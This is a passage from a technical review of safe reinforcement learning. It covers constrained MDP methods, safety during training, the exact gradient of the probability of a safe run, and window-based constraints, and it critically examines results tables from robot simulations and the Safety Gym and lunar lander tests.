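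Other researchers have also used the idea. *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* (2026) applies the 2021 theorem to teams whose agents keep their multipliers close together through repeated exchanges. In *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, Yu, Bae and Lee (2026) include the accumulated violation itself in the state. The penalty for a further violation depends on this total, so the reward function stays fixed during learning, whereas changing multipliers would keep altering it. For problems with finitely many states and actions, they prove that the total violation after $T$ steps grows at most roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$, even while the agent is still learning. But good steps offset bad ones in this total, so the bound doesn't rule out individual accidents.

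### Safety during training

In *Towards Safe Continuing Task Reinforcement Learning*, Calvo-Fullana, Chamon and Paternain (2021) identified two obstacles to learning safely outside a simulator. The robot must learn without anyone returning it to the start after each run, and the training runs must themselves be safe, because a robot can do damage long before it has a finished policy. They solved part of the first problem and left guarantees for the second to future work.

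Restarts matter because the policy gradient describes how to improve runs from a particular starting point. Without restarts, the robot can only estimate the gradient from its current position. The three researchers proved that this estimate still points in a useful direction if the robot would visit similar places from either starting point. The condition is easiest to meet early in training. Near the best policy, the true gradient is small, so slight differences between the two starting points can spoil the estimate.

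They also showed that the places visited will be similar if the robot's starting point stops affecting its position quickly compared with the time span over which rewards count. If this takes about 50 steps, for example, γ needs to be about 0.99. They admit that this number of steps is hard to estimate in practice. Their alternative bound depends on how often the robot visits its least-visited state, and becomes very weak when the robot is supposed to avoid parts of the room altogether.

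In the simulation, the robot had to learn to get past obstacles during one continuous run. The multiplier started at 20 to make the robot cautious, and it reached the goal after about 750 steps. The share of safe steps stayed above the required 0.99 throughout, but the robot entered obstacles a few times, so the run was unsafe by the definition that applies to a whole run.

The second problem is the subject of the 2025 paper by Mestres and colleagues. Their method is "anytime", meaning that a designer can stop training at any point and still have a policy that satisfies the average constraint. Write the constraint as $V_1(\theta) \leq 0$. At each iteration the algorithm looks for new parameters θ′ that improve the reward as much as possible while satisfying

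$$\alpha h V_1(\theta) + \nabla V_1(\theta)^\top(\theta' - \theta) + \frac{1}{2h}\lVert\theta' - \theta\rVert^2 \leq 0$$

The first term reflects the present safety margin, and the second predicts how the step will change it. The third allows for errors in that prediction, which grow with the size of the step. The constants α and $h$ control how quickly the policy may use up its margin and how far it may move. If $h$ is small enough, a step from a safe policy always leads to another safe policy.

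The resulting update looks like a primal-dual step, but the algorithm recalculates the multiplier from current estimates each time instead of building it up over many iterations. Since those estimates come from sampled runs, the guarantee for each update holds only with high probability, and only if the algorithm samples enough runs. It also needs a starting policy that is safe or nearly safe.

Mestres and colleagues compared their method with the Pennsylvania group's algorithm and with constrained policy optimization, an older method that restricts each policy change. They used two simulated robots, one that can move in any direction and one that has to steer. The table shows the share of policies during training that met the average constraint and, in brackets, the average return at the end of training, where closer to zero is better.

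| Method | Moves in any direction | Has to steer |
|---|---|---|
| Primal-dual, multiplier starts at 0 | 26.68% (−52.99) | 2.17% (−60.54) |
| Primal-dual, multiplier starts at 4 | 85.37% (−55.53) | 83.28% (−60.66) |
| Constrained policy optimization | 99.88% (−41.33) | 99.72% (−61.52) |
| Anytime method | 99.96% (−39.95) | 99.83% (−48.01) |

When the multiplier starts at zero, the robot ignores safety until violations raise it, so the low figures in the first row are unsurprising. The comparison may still be somewhat unfair to the primal-dual method. Both of its step sizes were 0.001 here, whereas the Pennsylvania group had used 0.1 for the policy and 0.05 for the multipliers.

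The constraint in this test was also loose. By the paper's formula, it guarantees only that about half of the first robot's runs are free of collisions, and nothing for the second robot. Even a strict constraint would not prevent all accidents during training. The first robot's training took 1,500 iterations of 100 runs each, so if every policy had been 99.9% safe, about 150 runs would still have ended in a collision.

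The same three researchers extended the method in *Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Anytime Safety Guarantees via Robust Safe Gradient Flow* (2025) so that it can learn from runs made with other policies. In 2026 work on a humanoid and a drone, Mestres and colleagues combined it with PPO, a widely used policy gradient algorithm. When the humanoid learned to squat without dropping below a minimum height, their method was safer than a primal-dual version of PPO and earned about the same reward. A fixed penalty did equally well once they had found the right weight, but that weight varied greatly between tasks.

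The formal guarantee is impractical for large networks. Suppose a policy has 100,000 parameters and no component of the gradient estimate from a single run exceeds 1. Under the 2026 formula, keeping the estimation errors below 0.01 with 99% probability would take about 35 billion runs per update. Mestres and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments used fewer runs than the theory requires and that their robots were considerably safer than the guarantee implies.

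## The exact gradient of the safety probability

Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and their colleagues had replaced the probability of a safe run with a lower bound, one minus the expected number of unsafe steps. Weiqin Chen, Dharmashankar Subramanian and Paternain set out to train on the probability itself. In 2022 they published a formula for its gradient, which they describe as the first explicit one.

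### The derivation

Write τ for a run, $p_\theta(\tau)$ for its probability under the policy, and $I(\tau)$ for a number that is 1 if the whole run is safe and 0 otherwise. The probability of a safe run is the sum of $p_\theta(\tau)I(\tau)$ over all possible runs. Only $p_\theta$ depends on θ, and its gradient equals $p_\theta$ times the gradient of its logarithm, so

$$\nabla_\theta P(\text{safe run}) = \sum_\tau p_\theta(\tau)\, I(\tau)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\tau) = \mathbb{E}\left[I(\tau)\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

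As in the ordinary policy gradient, the transition probabilities drop out, so a robot can estimate this gradient from its own runs.

Chen and colleagues derive the formula with a longer proof that works through the run one step at a time, and they acknowledge that it resembles the proofs of earlier policy gradient theorems. The logarithm trick is the basis of REINFORCE, an algorithm that Ronald Williams published in 1992, and it works for any score that one can compute from a finished run. In hindsight, the safety probability was easier to work with directly than the earlier search for a substitute suggests.

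The ordinary policy gradient weights each action's term by the reward that came after the action, whereas this gradient gives all actions in a run the same weight, 1 if the run stayed safe and 0 if it did not. If the robot scrapes a table at step 3, the run has already failed, so nothing the robot does in the next ninety steps affects the safety estimate.

### Unsafe runs contribute nothing

Suppose an agent acts safely with probability 0.9 at each of 20 steps, and any unsafe action takes it out of the safe set. Only $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%, of its runs are safe, and the gradient estimate is zero in the rest. With 100 steps, only about one run in 38,000 would give a nonzero estimate. The problem is worst early in training, when the agent is least safe. Meanwhile, the reward part of the update still changes the policy, with almost nothing to counteract it.

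A standard remedy is to subtract a constant from $I(\tau)$. This gives unsafe runs a negative weight without changing the expected value of the estimate, but it helps only a little here. If a single parameter sets the log-odds of acting safely at every step, the best constant reduces the variance of the estimate by only about 30%.

In 2023 Chen and colleagues offered a better estimate, of a type known as *actor-critic* because it combines a policy with a learned prediction of how well the policy will do. They split $I(\tau)$ into two factors. $C_t$ is 1 if the run has been safe up to step $t$ and 0 otherwise, and $Q_t$ is the probability that it will stay safe from step $t+1$ to the end, given the current state and action:

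$$\nabla_\theta P(\text{safe run}) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} C_t\, Q_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

In the 20-step example, a safe first action has a weight of $0.9^{19}$, about 0.14, whatever happens later. The estimate is zero only if the first action is unsafe, which happens in 10% of runs. With the single parameter and exact values of $Q_t$, the variance is about a fifth of the basic estimate's, so the agent needs about a fifth as many runs for the same precision.

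Chen and colleagues also prove a general theorem about variance, but it compares only the sums of the weights and leaves out the factor $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$. They call the claim about the full gradient estimate "merely an intuition".

The agent also has to learn $Q_t$, and any error in it can bias the gradient. In their navigation test, Chen and colleagues modelled $Q_t$ as an S-shaped function of the distance to the nearest obstacle, with two adjustable parameters. The distance must be measured after the robot moves, because a weight that depends only on the robot's position before it acted doesn't distinguish safe actions from unsafe ones, so its contribution to the gradient averages to zero.

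### What the average constraint costs

The 2023 paper also bounds the reward that a designer gives up by using the tightened average constraint. Let $P^\star$ be the best reward under the probabilistic constraint and $\hat{P}^\star$ the best under the tightened average. Then

$$\hat{P}^\star \leq P^\star \leq \hat{P}^\star + \lambda\,\delta\,\frac{T}{T+1}$$

where λ is the best multiplier of the tightened average problem. The left-hand inequality holds because every policy that meets the tightened average is also (1 − δ)-safe.

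To prove the right-hand bound, Chen and colleagues use the fact that every (1 − δ)-safe policy spends, on average, at least a share 1 − δ of its steps in the safe set. So $P^\star$ cannot exceed the best reward under an average constraint without slack. The thresholds with and without slack differ by $\delta T/(T+1)$, and λ is the rate at which the best reward starts to rise as the tighter threshold is loosened. The best reward is concave in the threshold, so this rate can only fall as the loosening continues.

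The bound can be very loose. In the earlier example with a short route and a safe detour, the average constraint reduced the reward by 9 units. The multiplier was 20 per unsafe step, or 2,000 per unit of the average over 100 steps. With δ = 0.05, the bound is therefore 99 units, although the rewards of the two routes differ by only 10.

When δ is zero, the two constraints are identical. A small δ does not guarantee a small loss, however, because λ also depends on δ and may grow as the requirement becomes harder to meet. In the navigation tests, the bound shrank at higher safety levels when the robot had a flexible policy, but there was no such trend in a different set-up with a cruder policy. The proof also assumes that the designer's policies can represent every possible policy.

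In *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, Lu and Yi (2026) give an example in which an average constraint loses very little reward but needs more data. They simulated a battery on a small power grid, where the total overload on the lines could exceed a budget in at most 15% of runs. The best policy under this requirement earned 4.464. The best policy under an average constraint strict enough to guarantee the same 15% limit earned 4.455, about 0.2% less. Their algorithm first estimated the transition probabilities, and with 5,000 samples for each state and action it chose the best policy in all 60 trials. With the average constraint and a margin for estimation error, it found no acceptable policy even with 10,000 samples.

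### A guarantee about the average policy

Chen and colleagues use their gradient in a primal-dual algorithm like the earlier one, but the multiplier now depends on whether the whole run was safe. They prove that the safety probability, averaged over all the policies produced during training, is at least 1 − δ in the long run. The multiplier adds up the shortfalls, so if it stays bounded, the average shortfall goes to zero.

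As in the task with a hub and two rooms, a good average over training does not guarantee that the last policy is good. If training alternates between policies that are 100% safe and policies that are 90% safe, the average is 95%, but the last policy may fail in a tenth of its runs.

The theorem also relies on the same strong assumption as the earlier convergence theorem, that the policy is nearly optimal before each change of the multiplier. In the navigation and lander tests, Chen and colleagues instead took a single gradient step before each change.

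### The 2022 and 2023 experiments

In the 2022 test, a simulated robot had to cross a map with five round obstacles. Chen and colleagues tried fixed values between 0.5 and 14 for the weight on safety, which they did not yet adjust automatically. Larger weights made the robot safer and lowered its reward. The hardest case took 2,000,000 runs of training.

The 2023 navigation test used the primal-dual algorithm with a safety target of 95%. Training lasted 250,000 runs and was repeated five times. Average safety approached the target under both gradient estimates, but faster and with less variation under the actor-critic estimate.

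Chen and colleagues then compared the two formulations with fixed weights, rewarding either each safe step or the whole run for being safe. They tested each policy on 500 runs. At the same level of safety, rewarding whole runs generally led to a higher return. The comparison is fairly clean because it doesn't depend on how much slack the designer chooses.

For a harder task, they used the lunar lander, a standard simulation in which a spacecraft must land gently between two flags. An agent trained without constraints learned to land but often flew fast, so they required a 95% probability that its speed would stay below 0.9 for the whole flight. They trained each method ten times and tested every resulting policy on 200 flights.

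| Method | Flights within the speed limit |
|---|---|
| No constraint | 84.3% |
| Average constraint | 89.0% |
| Exact gradient, basic estimate | 93.3% |
| Exact gradient, actor-critic estimate | 95.3% |

Only the actor-critic version reached the target, and it earned almost as much reward as the unconstrained agent. The agent trained with the basic estimate earned about as much as the one trained with the average constraint.

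Any policy that satisfies the tightened constraint is safe in at least 95% of flights, so at least some of the policies trained with the average constraint did not satisfy the tightened version. Either training fell short, or Chen and colleagues used a threshold of 95% without slack. In both cases, the experiment is weak evidence about the tightened constraint.

They also tested the methods on two tasks from Safety Gym, a standard set of simulations in which a robot has to reach a series of goals while avoiding hazards. They trained ten policies with each method and evaluated each policy five times. The table gives the means and spreads.

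| Method | Point robot, return | Point robot, safety (%) | Car, return | Car, safety (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 14.79 ± 5.15 | 80.59 ± 14.00 | 17.65 ± 2.93 | 79.88 ± 39.94 |
| Average constraint | 5.63 ± 5.90 | 89.39 ± 14.43 | 7.85 ± 7.42 | 89.38 ± 29.81 |
| Exact gradient, actor-critic | 6.76 ± 6.08 | 94.30 ± 5.34 | 14.62 ± 2.32 | 99.06 ± 2.02 |

For the point robot, the difference in return between the average constraint and the exact gradient is small compared with the spreads. The car results look more convincing, but the safety figures for the other two methods seem to depend on a few policies that were rarely safe. Percentages that average 79.88 can't have a standard deviation much above 40, and they reach 40 only if nearly all of them are close to 0 or 100. The figures for training without a constraint fit eight almost perfectly safe policies and two that were hardly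 ever safe. With the average constraint, they fit nine and one, so the two methods may differ by only one failed training run.

Chen and colleagues attribute the Safety Gym results to their bound on reward. The bound could explain why the exact gradient led to a higher return, but not why it was also safer.

### A constraint that covers both formulations

Chen and Paternain, two of the three researchers, soon reported in *Generalized Constraint for Probabilistic Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that the exact gradient does badly on long tasks. They attribute this to the high variance of its estimates and propose a compromise. Their constraint limits the expected number of unsafe windows in a run to δ, where a window is any $N+1$ consecutive steps and is unsafe if any of those steps is. This becomes the tightened average constraint when $N = 0$, because each window is a single step, and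 the probabilistic constraint when $N = T$, because the only window is the whole run. For any $N$ in between, the union bound still guarantees a (1 − δ)-safe policy.

However, the intermediate constraints are not always intermediate in strictness. If the robot touches an obstacle for one step in the middle of a long run, that counts as one unsafe step under the average constraint. With $N = 5$, the same touch makes six windows unsafe, so the intermediate constraint allows it in only a sixth as many runs as the average constraint does.

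This doesn't affect the experiments, because the algorithm uses windows only to shape the reward. The agent gets a bonus of λ at each step if the last $N+1$ steps were all safe, and λ rises or falls according to whether the whole run was safe. The windows change the feedback the agent gets during a run. After one unsafe step, an agent trained with $N = 5$ loses its bonus for six steps. With $N = T$, the agent gets no safety feedback until the end of the run.

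Chen and Paternain tested three values of $N$ with two simulated robots (a ball and a car) on three tasks. Runs lasted 200 steps and the target was 95%. The table shows the share of safe runs at the end of training, with the return in brackets.

| Task | Single steps (N = 0) | Six-step windows (N = 5) | Whole run (N = T) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, run along a track | 60% (373.84) | 87% (379.93) | 61% (3.14) |
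| Car, run along a track | 56% (240.69) | 88% (230.29) | 87% (71.16) |
| Ball, circle | 63% (103.30) | 84% (142.89) | 81% (18.05) |
| Car, circle | 75% (54.94) | 82% (63.69) | 96% (26.88) |
| Ball, reach goals | 66% (0.93) | 80% (1.48) | 76% (−0.66) |
| Car, reach goals | 89% (1.18) | 88% (1.69) | 97% (0.01) |

Six-step windows gave the best compromise in most tasks, but never reached 95%. Training on the whole run reached it twice, but in one of those cases the car achieved almost nothing apart from staying safe. These results are much less favourable to the exact probability than the 2023 ones, and agree better with those of Mestres and colleagues, who saw learning stall when they constrained it.

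### Later methods, and an objection to the goal

Lu and Yi point out that earlier methods, including the one by Chen and colleagues, typically offer no guarantee about the final policy based on a limited number of runs. Their method also follows the gradient of the probability of a violation, which they define as a run's total discounted cost exceeding a budget, and it reduces the variance by reusing information from previous updates. After training, the algorithm tests the candidate policy on fresh runs and either accepts it or reports that the result is inconclusive. Any accepted policy meets the constraint with a confidence that the designer chooses.

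The test requires many runs when the tolerated risk is small. With δ = 0.05, a margin of 0.02 and 95% confidence, Lu and Yi's formula requires about 18,400 runs, and the policy passes if at most 4% of them violate the constraint. With δ = 0.001 and a margin of 0.0004, it requires about 46 million. A statistical test designed for rare events would need far fewer. Training is also not guaranteed to find a policy that passes, since the theory only shows that it gets close, on average, to a point where small changes no longer help.

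Cordiano and colleagues, who plan with a known model, prove that their algorithm converges to a single policy that is both optimal and safe enough. But the proof doesn't cover the errors of the neural network that approximates the solution in their experiment. They allowed a simulated vehicle to hit an obstacle in up to 10% of runs. From one starting point, it did so in 4.5% of 200 runs. When they tried 185 starting points, the collision rate exceeded the limit from 17 of them and reached 71% from the worst.

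Schmid, Miller and colleagues (2026) raise a more basic objection in *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control*. They argue that the standard problem, which Chen and colleagues also solve, can reward deliberate failure because it maximises the average reward over all runs, including the unsafe ones. If failing loses little reward, the best policy fails as often as the constraint allows. For example, a robot that loses reward for every step away from its charger may do better by crashing early if a crash ends the run.

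In Schmid and colleagues' simplest example, one action has zero cost but is always unsafe, and another has a cost of 1 and is safe half the time. If the designer requires 25% safety, the standard solution chooses the zero-cost action in half of all runs and is safe in 25%. Schmid and colleagues instead count only the cost of safe runs, and only as many of those runs as are needed to meet the requirement. The policy can then choose the other action every time, which doubles its safety to 50% without raising the cost of the safe runs.

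They also simulated a delivery robot that had to reach its target safely with 60% probability. Under the standard policy, the robot sometimes abandoned the delivery to save energy and otherwise took a long, safe route. With the new objective, the average cost of a successful delivery fell from 21.8 to 19.7. The tightened average constraint creates the same incentive to save energy by failing, but it allows fewer failures.
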